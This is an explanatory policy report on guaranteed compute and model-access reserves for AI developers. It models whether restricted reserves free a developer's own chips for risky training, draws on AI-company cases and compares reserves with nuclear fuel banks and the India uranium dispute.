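# Guaranteed compute and model access reserves: do they free AI developers' own resources for risky training?

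## Guaranteed reserves of compute and model access: what they are and the objection to them

In a guaranteed compute reserve, a supplier promises AI developers computing power, or the use of a finished AI model, if their normal supply fails. The supplier could be a government, a group of allies, an international body or a company. Oil importers have long kept emergency stocks for a similar reason, and suppliers of nuclear fuel have set up fuel banks. The idea is new for AI, and most of what is now called a "reserve" is a different kind of arrangement.

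The main objection to such a reserve is that a developer could use it for everyday work and put more of its own machines into training that the supplier would never have agreed to support. Critics of nuclear trade with India similarly argued that imported uranium for power stations would free India's domestic uranium for weapons. How far this objection applies to AI depends on what a developer would have done with its machines without the reserve.

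### Compute, models and access

Compute means computing power and whatever provides it. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) include services, hardware and infrastructure in the term, and add that in AI discussions it often means just the specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that fill AI data centres. Training builds a model by using the chips to process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

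A developer can let others use its model in two main ways. It can hand over the weights, after which anyone with a copy can run the model on any adequate hardware and fine-tune it, meaning train it further for new purposes. Or it can keep the weights and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer can limit, monitor and cut off use through an API, but it loses that control once it hands over the weights.

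The objection to reserves rests on the fact that training and inference run on much the same hardware. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes compute as a flexible resource that can train new models, fine-tune existing ones or power applications. But some chips don't suit training and inference equally well. Nagar and Eaves, for example, class Nvidia's H20 as an inference chip.

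### What makes an arrangement a reserve

A reserve is defined by who supplies it, who may use it, what event triggers access, and what the recipient then gets. Suppliers will usually also name a covered use, which is the work the reserve is meant for, such as continuing to serve existing customers.

A reserve's trigger is the event that opens it, such as the bankruptcy of a cloud company, an export ban or physical damage. The trigger entitles the recipient to a draw, which is actual use of the reserve as opposed to the right to use it. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, reports that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 caused outages in banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A working reserve would have given those countries somewhere else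 to run the services.

What the recipient gets matters just as much. If the supplier delivers raw compute, the recipient can keep running its own model on the supplier's machines, and it can also train there unless something prevents it. API access provides only the outputs of the supplier's model. These are far harder to turn into a training run, but they can still help with one, because developers train later models on synthetic data, and Dennis and colleagues point out that generating large amounts of good synthetic data requires powerful models. If the supplier delivers model weights, the recipient needs its own chips to run them.

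A reserve is a promise to provide compute if a developer's usual supplier fails. An ordinary cloud contract sells capacity for a fee, but if the cloud company itself fails, the customer may end up with a claim for damages and no chips. An ordinary subsidy provides compute or lowers its price today, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and doesn't guarantee next year's supply. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a developer can arrange its own spare compute, or buffer, by paying a second cloud company for standby capacity or keeping some chips idle for emergencies. A reserve replaces part of that buffer, usually at someone else's expense.

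Loan guarantees also fall outside the definition, although public argument in late 2025 tended to conflate them with compute reserves. A November 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's site recounts an interview in which Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for the company's investment in data centres. She later said that the word had muddied her point. Such a backstop protects lenders if the borrower cannot pay. It may well lead to more data centres, but it does not provide compute to a developer whose supply has failed.

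A reserve's effect also depends on whether recipients trust the guarantee. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could break a promise to share, leaving recipients who had planned around it more exposed than if they had never received it. A recipient that expects this will rely on the reserve less and, for better or worse, change its own plans less than the supplier's announcement would suggest.

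### Proposals and programmes in late 2026

As of December 2026, no guarantee of fallback compute or model access for AI developers appears to be in force. Several proposals and programmes come close but fall short in different ways.

OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI*, a short policy paper from June 2025, proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve" that would contractually secure long-term access to the compute needed to keep the United States ahead in AI. It cited the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil stock, as an inspiration, but the mechanism it sketched is closer to a bulk purchase. OpenAI compared the reserve with the multi-decade contracts through which data-centre projects secure electricity, and such contracts deliver continuously rather than holding a supply in storage until a disruption. OpenAI expected the reserve to reassure investors and so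 speed up the building of power plants and other energy infrastructure. The proposal is two paragraphs long and doesn't specify what would trigger use of the reserve, who could draw on it, or on what terms.

Five months later, in November 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a strategic national reserve of computing power "makes a lot of sense" but should serve the government, not private companies, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. Under that version, AI developers would not receive the compute, so the objection about their own chips would mostly not apply. Neither version seems to have gone beyond a proposal.

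Unlike OpenAI's idea, California's CalCompute is based on a statute. Nagar and Eaves call it a public AI compute reserve for startups and researchers, and Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) described it as an initiative to look into a public GPU cluster for startups and non-profit researchers. The law, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public cloud computing cluster, if possible within the University of California. The consortium is to recommend how the state should choose users and projects, so eligibility is still undecided. The statute does not make access depend on a failure of supply elsewhere. If the state builds CalCompute, it will be a public computing service for everyday use, and so a reserve only in a loose sense.

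It is also some way from being built. The provision takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it, and in May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the appropriation, reported that the consortium still had no members. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027 and would give California only a design, without any chips. The State of California's register of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no filing in August 2026. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the University of California, the preferred host, was considering AI systems of its own in November 2026 but had made no formal proposal. The university had just announced another deal with OpenAI to give ChatGPT to students.

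The most developed scheme for model access is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield. (IAEA stands for the International Atomic Energy Agency and NPT for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies pool money for very large computing clusters and train the most advanced models there. Users in the participating countries would reach the resulting model through a central API, or the partnership would securely transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could fine-tune the model and offer access themselves. Belfield compares this with a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, and wants monitors to make sure that licensees neither copy the model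 nor fine-tune it into something dangerous.

Members would have this access as a standing benefit, without having to show that another supplier had failed them. The scheme therefore has no trigger and is not strictly a fallback guarantee. It is not a firm guarantee either, since Belfield expects the United States to make most of the decisions and have the greatest access. At a later stage, chipmakers would sell the newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively, to the partnership, and older ones would go to licensed users afterwards. A developer outside the partnership would then have less advanced compute of its own to redirect. Belfield expected institutions of this sort to take years or decades to build, and this one remains a proposal.

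Dennis and colleagues at GovAI offer a catalogue instead of a single scheme. They sort what leading AI countries and companies could share into three groups:

- Resources for developing AI: compute, technical talent, data, and information about how developers train their models. Compute could come from a common pool, somewhat as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or from subsidies for chips and cloud services.
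- Access to finished systems, through applications, APIs or freely downloadable weights, with public subsidies or lower prices for poorer users.
- Financial proceeds, such as a share of company profits or of tax revenue.

A supplier could attach a fallback guarantee to either of the first two groups, but the catalogue concerns regular sharing. According to the report, a supplier of cloud compute can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. That is convenient for the supplier but close to the opposite of what a recipient wants from a guarantee.

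Existing programmes that provide compute mostly serve science. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot that began in January 2024, has supported more than 800 research projects with public machines and corporate donations. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot gained an operations centre in September 2026 but still lacked permanent status. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the consortium behind the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to scientific research. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* lists the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors.

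A further $100 million in credits was to come from National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from several cloud providers. Its customers will be able to reserve capacity for large projects, but these reservations carry no promise of rescue. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian report of a Politico story, explains that recipients cannot turn such credits into cash or spend them on anything except compute. This restriction offers limited protection against misuse because it covers only the credits, and recipients can still do as they like with the money or chips they would otherwise have used for the same work.

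### The objection in its simplest form

An imaginary lab has 100,000 identical chips and uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 to train new models. A supplier lets the lab use a reserve, but only to serve customers, and the lab moves half its customer traffic there. This frees 30,000 of the lab's own chips, which it adds to its training cluster, expanding it from 40,000 chips to 70,000. An inspector who examined every machine in the reserve would find no breach of the terms, because those machines only answered customers' questions.

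The 30,000 chips are freed compute, meaning the developer's own compute that the reserve makes available for other uses. The objection applies when the developer spends it on risky training, meaning training that could produce dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards and that the supplier does not want to support. Economists use the term fungibility for the degree to which a resource given for one purpose lets the recipient spend more on another. Dennis and colleagues describe cash as more fungible than compute or model access because cash can buy anything. As the example of the lab shows, help in kind can also be fungible if the recipient was already paying for the same thing.

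A strict trigger for using the reserve makes the example less extreme, but the problem remains. Suppose the lab may draw on the reserve only after a cloud company that carries part of its customer traffic has failed. The reserve would still let the lab continue a training run when it might otherwise have had to take chips out of training to keep its customers.

The usual safeguard for shared compute does not solve this problem. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify the workloads on shared machines to verify that recipients do not train high-risk models there. This check would catch a lab that trained such a model on the reserve, but not one that trained it on its own machines.

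Extra chips matter to a lab because, as Belfield notes, training the most capable systems takes months and occupies a large fraction of a company's computing power. For the same reason, the objection is weak against programmes like CalCompute. In the Marketplace report, Russell Wald, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says even the best-equipped universities have a few hundred advanced GPUs, while the largest technology companies have hundreds of thousands. Even if a public cluster took over all of a university's computing, the freed chips would fall far short of what frontier training takes.

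### The opposite hope

Assured access might also lead a developer to build and train less. A lab or country may be training its own models partly because it fears that others will cut it off, and a guarantee reduces that fear. Forgone training is risky training that a recipient gives up because it can rely on the reserve. Dennis and colleagues argue that if leading AI countries credibly promise to share the benefits of AI, a country that is behind may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by entering a risky and uncertain race. They also caution that some kinds of sharing could make a race more intense.

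The same reserve could have both effects. A developer might drop plans for a new data centre because it trusts the guarantee, and still move chips it already has from serving customers to training. Evidence that recipients build less would therefore not settle the question by itself, because the question is how much risky training they do with all the resources they control.

### Firms and states as recipients

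The strength of both arguments depends on who receives the reserve. A leading AI company both trains models and serves customers, so it can move its own chips from one use to the other. It also has a great deal of compute to move. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* puts OpenAI's planned infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Guaranteed access seems less likely to persuade such a company to forgo training. It can use a rival's API during an outage, but it sells its own model and can hardly give up training without becoming a different business. A smaller company that trains only because it fears losing access to other companies' models is more likely to stop.

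For states, the link between a reserve and risky training is usually less direct. A reserve may save a government money on data centres, but the savings would have to pass through budgets, ministries and national companies before they funded a training run, and they may never do so. Many countries also have little compute to free. Dennis and colleagues observe that the United States and China control far more compute than anyone else, so the simple form of the objection applies mainly to the few states that could feasibly run advanced AI projects.

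Whether a reserve would lead a state to train less depends on why the state wanted its own AI. Stauffacher distinguishes wanting to control data centres and cloud services, which he regards mainly as a matter of resilience, from wanting to train frontier-class models at home. A reserve helps with the first aim but offers much less to a government with the second. Such a government may see a foreign guarantee as another form of dependence, particularly if the supplier forbids it to develop competing models. However, states can accept obligations that cover everything on their territory. Stauffacher wants access and limits on extreme risks negotiated together, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he says much of the Global South believes the treaty has delivered less peaceful technology than it promised. He argues that access to AI would have to be real, funded and early to be credible.

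## How a reserve frees a developer's own compute

The imaginary lab that moved 30,000 chips from serving customers to training is an extreme case. It served no extra customers with the reserve, had no spare chips to begin with, and put every freed chip into training. A real developer would probably move fewer chips to training. It might also keep fewer spare chips because a supplier has promised to provide more if needed, an effect the example left out. The small model below separates these effects. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

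### The model

A developer's own compute, K, is everything it controls, including chips it rents. Before the reserve exists, the developer divides this compute among three uses:

K = S + B + T

S is the compute the developer spends on the covered use, B is its buffer, and T is the compute it spends on risky training. Real developers also do other things, including harmless research, but leaving these out at first keeps the arithmetic short.

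The developer then gets a reserve and draws an amount D from it for the covered use. The additionality, a, is the share of the draw that goes to covered work the developer would not otherwise have done, such as serving more customers. The rest, (1 − a)D, takes over work that the developer's own chips were doing and so frees an equal amount of its own compute. The guarantee also lets the developer shrink its buffer by b, so the freed compute is (1 − a)D + b.

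Some of this goes to risky training, and p is the share that does. The remainder might go to harmless research, to more customers, or to other companies as rented capacity. Forgone training, F, counts in the other direction. Putting these together gives:

Change in risky training = p[(1 − a)D + b] − F

The break-even value of F is p[(1 − a)D + b]. The reserve adds to risky training if the developer forgoes less than this, and reduces it if the developer forgoes more. The comparison is with what the developer would have done at the same date without the reserve, so a fast-growing company may well train more every year and still be forgoing some training because of the guarantee.

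### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 60 to serve customers, keeps 15 as a buffer and spends 25 on risky training. A supplier promises it 30 units. The lab may use 20 of these straight away, but only to serve customers. The other 10 are on standby in case the lab's own supply fails.

The lab draws the 20 units. With a = 0.4, 8 of them serve customers whom the lab would otherwise have turned away, and 12 replace its own chips. The standby promise also lets it cut its buffer by 10. Together, these changes free 22 units of its own compute, and with p = 0.5 it puts 11 of them into risky training.

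| Use of compute | Without the reserve | With the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, lab's own chips | 60 | 48 |
| Buffer | 15 | 5 |
| Risky training | 25 | 36 |
| Other uses | 0 | 11 |
| Total of the lab's own compute | 100 | 100 |
| Serving customers, supplier's chips | 0 | 20 |

This assumes F = 0. To break even, the lab would have to give up 11 units of risky training, 44% of the 25 it started with. If it gave up 15, risky training would fall by 4 units, to 21.

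Now suppose the supplier offers only the 10 units on standby and the lab never uses them, so D is zero. The lab still cuts its buffer by 10 units and puts half of that into risky training, which rises from 25 to 30 units. The supplier could truthfully report that the reserve was never used, even though it increased the lab's risky training by a fifth.

In this example, each unit released from the buffer adds 0.5 units of risky training, while each unit drawn adds only 0.3, because some of the draw goes to extra customers and none of the buffer was serving anyone. A supplier that monitors only draws would miss the effect of the buffer.

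The results depend heavily on p, which multiplies everything except F. If p were 0.1, risky training would rise by only 2.2 units. Raising additionality is less effective, because the smaller buffer would still add 5 even if every unit drawn served new customers (a = 1). No AI reserve is in force yet, so estimates of these quantities have to come from comparable programmes in other fields and from what AI developers do with compute now.

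### Why help in kind can act like cash

The supplier in the example restricted its 20 units to serving customers, but this did little to prevent the increase in training. Economists have a general explanation from their work on in-kind transfers, which are gifts of particular goods or services instead of money. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008) gives paternalism as the traditional justification for such gifts, meaning that the giver cares about what the recipient consumes. A supplier that wants to support a lab's customers but not its training runs has a similar motive.

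Whether the restriction works depends on the size of the gift. In the textbook account in *The Form of Transfers* (2024), a recipient is indifferent between goods and their value in cash if, given the cash, it would have consumed at least that amount of the goods. Economists call such a transfer inframarginal. For example, a household that spends $400 a month on food and receives $200 in food vouchers can use the vouchers for half its groceries and spend the $200 it saves on anything it likes. This leaves it as well off as $200 in cash would, unless it wants to spend less than $200 on food.

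The household will probably still buy more food, because it is richer. But *SNAP and Food Consumption*, a study of the US food-benefit programme, notes that the increase will be smaller than the benefit. In the model, a is the increase as a share of the benefit.

The lab would run far more than 20 units of customer traffic anyway, so its draw of 20 units is inframarginal. In the textbook account, compute restricted to serving customers is then worth exactly as much to the lab as unrestricted compute. The lab would have put 8 of 20 unrestricted units into serving customers, so a is 0.4 with or without the supplier's rule. Additionality then depends only on the developer's own priorities.

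The rule does have an effect once the draw is large compared with the covered use. Suppose the supplier allows the reserve to be used only for hospital software, which takes up 5 units of the lab's own compute. A draw of 20 can free at most those 5 units, because the lab has no other chips doing that work. The other 15 units must provide additional services to hospitals or stand idle. In general, a draw cannot free more compute than the covered use was taking up, so (1 − a)D cannot exceed S. The original example is far from this limit. At a = 0.4, the lab would have to draw 100 units to move all 60 of its own off customer traffic.

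Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, found that recipients spend much more of their food benefits on food than they would of an equal amount of cash, even when the theory predicts no difference. *How do American families spend food benefits?*, from Microeconomic Insights, gives an example in which a $200 benefit raises monthly grocery spending by a little over $100, while $200 in cash might raise it by about $20. In the model's terms, the label raises *a* from about 0.1 to slightly over 0.5.

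AI companies may not behave like these households. Their internal budgets may keep compute where it is, but executives can override them. According to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes bypasses the company's formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important.

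Outsiders would also have trouble measuring additionality. In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. This was an ordinary commercial deal, not a reserve. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic said it would use the capacity mainly to relax customers' usage limits on its Claude models. Paying customers had been running into message caps and slowdowns at peak hours, so much of the new compute probably served demand that Anthropic had been turning away.

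However, Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it between training, research and serving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Customers could see that their limits had gone up, but not whether Anthropic had also moved some of its other chips from serving to training.

The theory applies most directly to gifts. If a developer pays the full market price for what it draws from the reserve, and could have rented the same chips elsewhere at that price, the reserve frees none of its resources. But when chips are scarce, the right to buy them can be valuable even at full price. The Hindustan Times article reports that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on one-year contracts rose by 60% in a year, and that cloud companies had begun to demand contracts of several years, often with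 as much as 30% of the cost upfront. A developer that can avoid such terms by using the reserve has received something close to a gift.

### How a guarantee shrinks the buffer

AI developers have good reason to want spare compute. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warns in its investor prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Some AI companies hedge by signing contracts for more capacity than they expect to use. This is expensive, and a start-up that signs too many leases can go bankrupt.

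Companies that hold stocks of goods face a similar choice, and many use a standard rule to decide how much extra to keep. As Amazon Business gives it:

Safety stock = z × σ × √(lead time)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of demand, or how far demand typically differs from its average. If a company plans from forecasts, ASCM, a professional association for supply-chain managers, recommends using the standard deviation of the forecast error instead. The lead time is how long it takes to get more stock. The factor z depends on how often the company is willing to run out. In Baudin's (2012) table, avoiding a shortage 99% of the time requires a z of 2.33, and 99.9% requires 3.09.

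Compute differs from ordinary stock in that nobody can store an unused hour of chip time. The buffer is therefore spare capacity and not a pile of goods, but the same rule can give a rough idea of its size. Suppose the gap between the compute the lab needs and the compute it has varies with a standard deviation of 6 units, and that the lab can get replacement compute within one planning period, so the square root equals 1. If the lab chooses a z of 2.5, it will run short in about one period in 160, and its buffer will be:

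B = z × σ = 2.5 × 6 = 15

A supplier now guarantees an amount G. The lab can get the same protection with a smaller buffer of its own:

B = (z × σ) − G, but never less than zero

With G = 10, the lab needs only 5 units of its own and can release the other 10, which is the value of b in the worked example. A guarantee of 30 units would let the lab release only 15, because that is all it has.

G is the amount the lab expects to receive. If it expects only half of the 10 units, perhaps because other developers would draw on the reserve in the same crisis, it will cut its buffer by 5. If it doesn't believe the guarantee at all, b and F stay the same, and the reserve has an effect only when the lab actually draws on it.

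A lab needs a larger buffer when replacement compute takes longer to arrive, so a guarantee could release more. If the lead time were four periods instead of one, the buffer would double to 30, because it grows with the square root of the lead time (provided the errors in different periods are unrelated). Anthropic's filing describes capacity that the company bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so lead times in this industry can be long.

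The rule is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Factory Physics, which advises manufacturers, recommends this kind of formula only when variation is well below average demand, and AI developers have made much larger forecasting errors. Anthropic planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for as much as eightyfold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* (2026). No affordable buffer would cover a miss of that size. The formula also assumes many small fluctuations, whereas the failure of a cloud company removes a large block of compute at once. Baudin says he had seen only one attempt to use the formula in practice, and that it failed.

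Some developers may have little idle compute to release. Anthropic's filing reports that customer demand consistently exceeded the compute available. When the company runs short, it buys extra capacity on short contracts at a higher unit price. A guarantee might save such a company money without freeing many chips.

Other developers already use their spare capacity. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in an account reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* that it serves customers from all its inference machines during the day and moves some of them to research and training at night, when traffic is low. If the lab in the example were already running interruptible training jobs on its 15 spare units, releasing 10 of them would add much less than 10 units of new training. The lab would mainly gain the ability to run those jobs without interruption.

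A developer that rents its buffer may not be able to release it quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Google a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic no longer needed some of that capacity as a buffer, it would still be paying for the chips and would have good reason to use them for something else. But either side can end Anthropic's lease with SpaceX with 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in early 2027. Giving up that capacity would free money instead of chips, which Anthropic could spend on anything.

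### Draws in an emergency

The formula for the change in risky training assumes that the developer's own compute is intact when it draws on the reserve. When the developer's own supply fails, K shrinks, and the reserve's effect depends on what the developer would have cut without the reserve.

Suppose the same lab has its full buffer of 15 units when a cloud company providing 30 of its 100 units fails. The buffer covers half the loss, leaving the lab 15 units short. A lab determined to keep all its customers would take those 15 units from training, which would fall from 25 units to 10. If a reserve supplies them instead, training stays at 25. The reserve has then preserved 15 units of risky training that would otherwise have stopped, even though nothing appears to have changed. If the lab would have split the cut equally between customers and training, the reserve preserves 7.5 units of training.

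OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in March 2025, when a surge in demand for its new image generator, rather than a failure of supply, caused it to run out of compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had made "some very painful decisions" to move compute from research to serving users (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*). It also limited how many images people could make (Fortune, 2025) and slowed down some features (Okemwa, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*).

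A reserve that covered the surge would have spared some of OpenAI's research, though not all of that research is risky training. Anthropic's compute shortage in 2026 led customers to complain about usage limits and outages, which suggests that it, too, did not shift enough compute from training to protect them fully. If a company rations its customers' usage, much of the compute it drew from a reserve in an emergency would go to those customers, and less would preserve training.

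The emergency effect and the buffer effect overlap, so adding them in full would count the same compute twice. Suppose the lab has a standby guarantee of 10 units and has already cut its buffer from 15 to 5. When the cloud company fails, the lab has 5 units of its own and 10 from the supplier, the same total it would have had without the reserve. It must still take another 15 units from training and other work. It has already benefited from the guarantee by having 10 more units for everyday use. An emergency draw spares the lab further cuts only to the extent that the guarantee exceeds the reduction in its buffer.

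### When more compute does not mean more training

Freed chips add to training only if a shortage of chips was limiting it, or in economists' terms, was the binding constraint. An AI developer that lacks researchers, data or money for electricity may not be able to train more even with more chips. In the worked example, 11 units of freed compute went to risky training. If the lab had only enough researchers to use 28 units in total for this training, it would rise by 3 units and the other 8 would go elsewhere.

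Musk's AI company xAI seems to have had chips it could not use well. It reportedly used less than half the capacity of its Colossus data centre in 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*, which draws on New York Times reporting. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now rents compute to Anthropic and Google. TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete* takes its title from the name Musk gave an engineering team's group chat that August. With so much capacity idle, a reserve that freed more would probably have done little for xAI's training in 2025.

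The binding constraint is less clear. More than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the takeover, according to *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026), an AFP report in Kenya's The Standard, but they left too late to explain idle chips in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Colossus 1 was inefficient for training because it combined different types of GPU. If so, xAI may have been short of suitable compute despite having plenty overall. The constraint can also change, and Musk has said that SpaceX might need the leased capacity back.

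At Google, by contrast, a shortage of compute seems to hold back some research. The Hindustan Times article reports that Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher, left for OpenAI shortly after telling one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Freed chips would be much more likely to be used for training at a company where teams compete for them.

A developer with chips it cannot use may rent them out. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that, according to brokers, some start-ups have been quietly trying to do this. Renting out chips lowers p for the recipient of the reserve, but the tenant may use them for risky training. The model includes only the recipient's training, so it would leave out the tenant's.

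Whether a developer can use the freed chips for a large training run also depends on where they are. Large runs need thousands of GPUs with very fast connections between them, whereas a developer can serve customers from many small sites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that both companies have looked for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet demand from users while they wait for much larger ones. Chips at such a site could run small experiments or generate training data, but they could not join a large run elsewhere. But the developer chooses which chips to free. If it also serves some customers from a large cluster, it can send that traffic to the reserve, keep serving other customers from the small sites, and train on the cluster.

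## Nuclear fuel banks and the dispute over uranium for India

Governments have argued for decades over whether supplying nuclear fuel helps a country build weapons or gives it a reason to do without the technology for making them. Advocates of fuel banks hope that a country that can count on buying fuel will not build its own fuel plants. The complaint that supplied fuel frees a country's own material for bombs comes mainly from a separate dispute over supplying uranium to India, which involved an ordinary supply agreement rather than a fuel bank.

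### Why enrichment serves both fuel and weapons

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors split to produce energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, known as low-enriched uranium (LEU), while uranium weapons typically use about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238, usually with fast-spinning centrifuges.

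Making reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Removing 825 atoms of uranium-238 leaves 175 atoms, of which 4% are uranium-235, enough for reactor fuel. Removing another 167 leaves eight atoms, seven of them uranium-235, which is close to weapons grade. (Real plants also lose some uranium-235.) Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, therefore sees no technological barrier between making reactor fuel and making bomb material.

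A country can also make weapons from plutonium. Reactors turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. India makes its warheads mainly from plutonium, and most of its reactors run on natural, unenriched uranium. The same tonne of uranium can therefore fuel a power station or a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs, much as the same chip can serve customers or train a model.

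### How the two fuel banks work

Plans for international control of nuclear fuel go back to 1946, when a US report called for a UN authority to own all uranium deposits. Yudin writes that this plan and several from the 1970s and 1980s failed, largely for lack of political will. Interest revived after a covert Iranian enrichment plant was exposed in 2003, and two fuel banks eventually opened.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities around the world, owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) at a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, the bank began operating on 17 October 2019 and received the last of its stock that December.

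The IAEA sets strict conditions for requesting fuel. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted supply to a nuclear power plant, and the country must be unable to get LEU from the market, from another government or in any other way. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the agency inspect all its nuclear material. The agency's latest annual report must have concluded that the country diverted no declared material, and the agency's Board of Governors must not be considering any problem with the country's safeguards. The Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria.

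The recipient pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor, and it may not enrich the LEU further, reprocess it or pass it on without the agency's agreement.

Russia pays for the other bank, a reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia that opened in December 2010. The IAEA valued the stock at roughly $250 million when it signed the agreement with Russia in March 2010. Recipients buy through the agency at the market spot price, and the proceeds refill the reserve. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* describes the intended users as countries that, for political reasons, cannot buy LEU on the open market.

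According to Harvey's 2010 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, any IAEA member that is a non-nuclear-weapon state and complies with its non-proliferation obligations may take part in the reserve. It does not have to give up enrichment, but it loses access if its supplier cut it off for breaking those obligations or for failing to pay.

Neither bank appears to have supplied any fuel so far. World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve* includes a sceptical comment from 2010 that nobody had yet described a situation in which governments would refuse fuel to a country meeting its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA. Harvey also thought few countries, or none, might join if most trusted the commercial market.

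The banks are also small. Harvey puts the Angarsk reserve at two full loads for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. That could keep one or two reactors running through a dispute, but it would be little help to a country with 20.

### What developing countries objected to

The main opposition to the fuel banks came from the countries they were supposed to help, those that buy nuclear fuel. Yudin reports that some of them saw the proposals as an attempt to take away their right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They also feared that suppliers would form a cartel, and that the banks would add another kind of discrimination to a treaty that already gives five nuclear-armed states a special status.

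In May 2009 the Non-Aligned states, a large bloc of mostly African, Asian and South American countries, rejected in principle any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear activities on the ground that they were "sensitive". Harvey thinks such countries correctly understood the aim of the fuel banks. The governments behind the banks wanted fewer national enrichment plants and, because they could not get a ban, hoped to achieve this by offering an attractive alternative.

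Because of these objections, discussions between suppliers and buyers led to voluntary schemes that do not require any country to give up enrichment. The same terms apply at the international enrichment centre that Russia and Kazakhstan set up at Angarsk, which sells enrichment services without sharing the technology. This concession made the banks politically possible, but it also lets a country have guaranteed access to fuel and still build its own enrichment plant.

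Neither Yudin nor Harvey records anyone objecting that a fuel bank would free a country's own material for weapons. The best-known critics to raise that objection (Henry Sokolski, Daryl Kimball, Joseph Cirincione, and the physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar and their colleagues) were criticizing the US agreement with India.

The objection that supplied fuel frees a country's own uranium for weapons applies only weakly to fuel banks. A country without enrichment plants makes no low-enriched uranium (LEU) of its own, so drawing on the bank can't free any. If it takes 30 tonnes from the bank, it imports 30 tonnes less from elsewhere, and it pays full price for what it takes. It might keep a smaller stock of spare fuel because the bank exists, but spare reactor fuel is of little use for a uranium bomb without an enrichment plant.

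A country with its own enrichment plant could, in principle, buy fuel from a bank and use its centrifuges for something else. The IAEA's eligibility rule covers this case because inspectors would also have access to those centrifuges.

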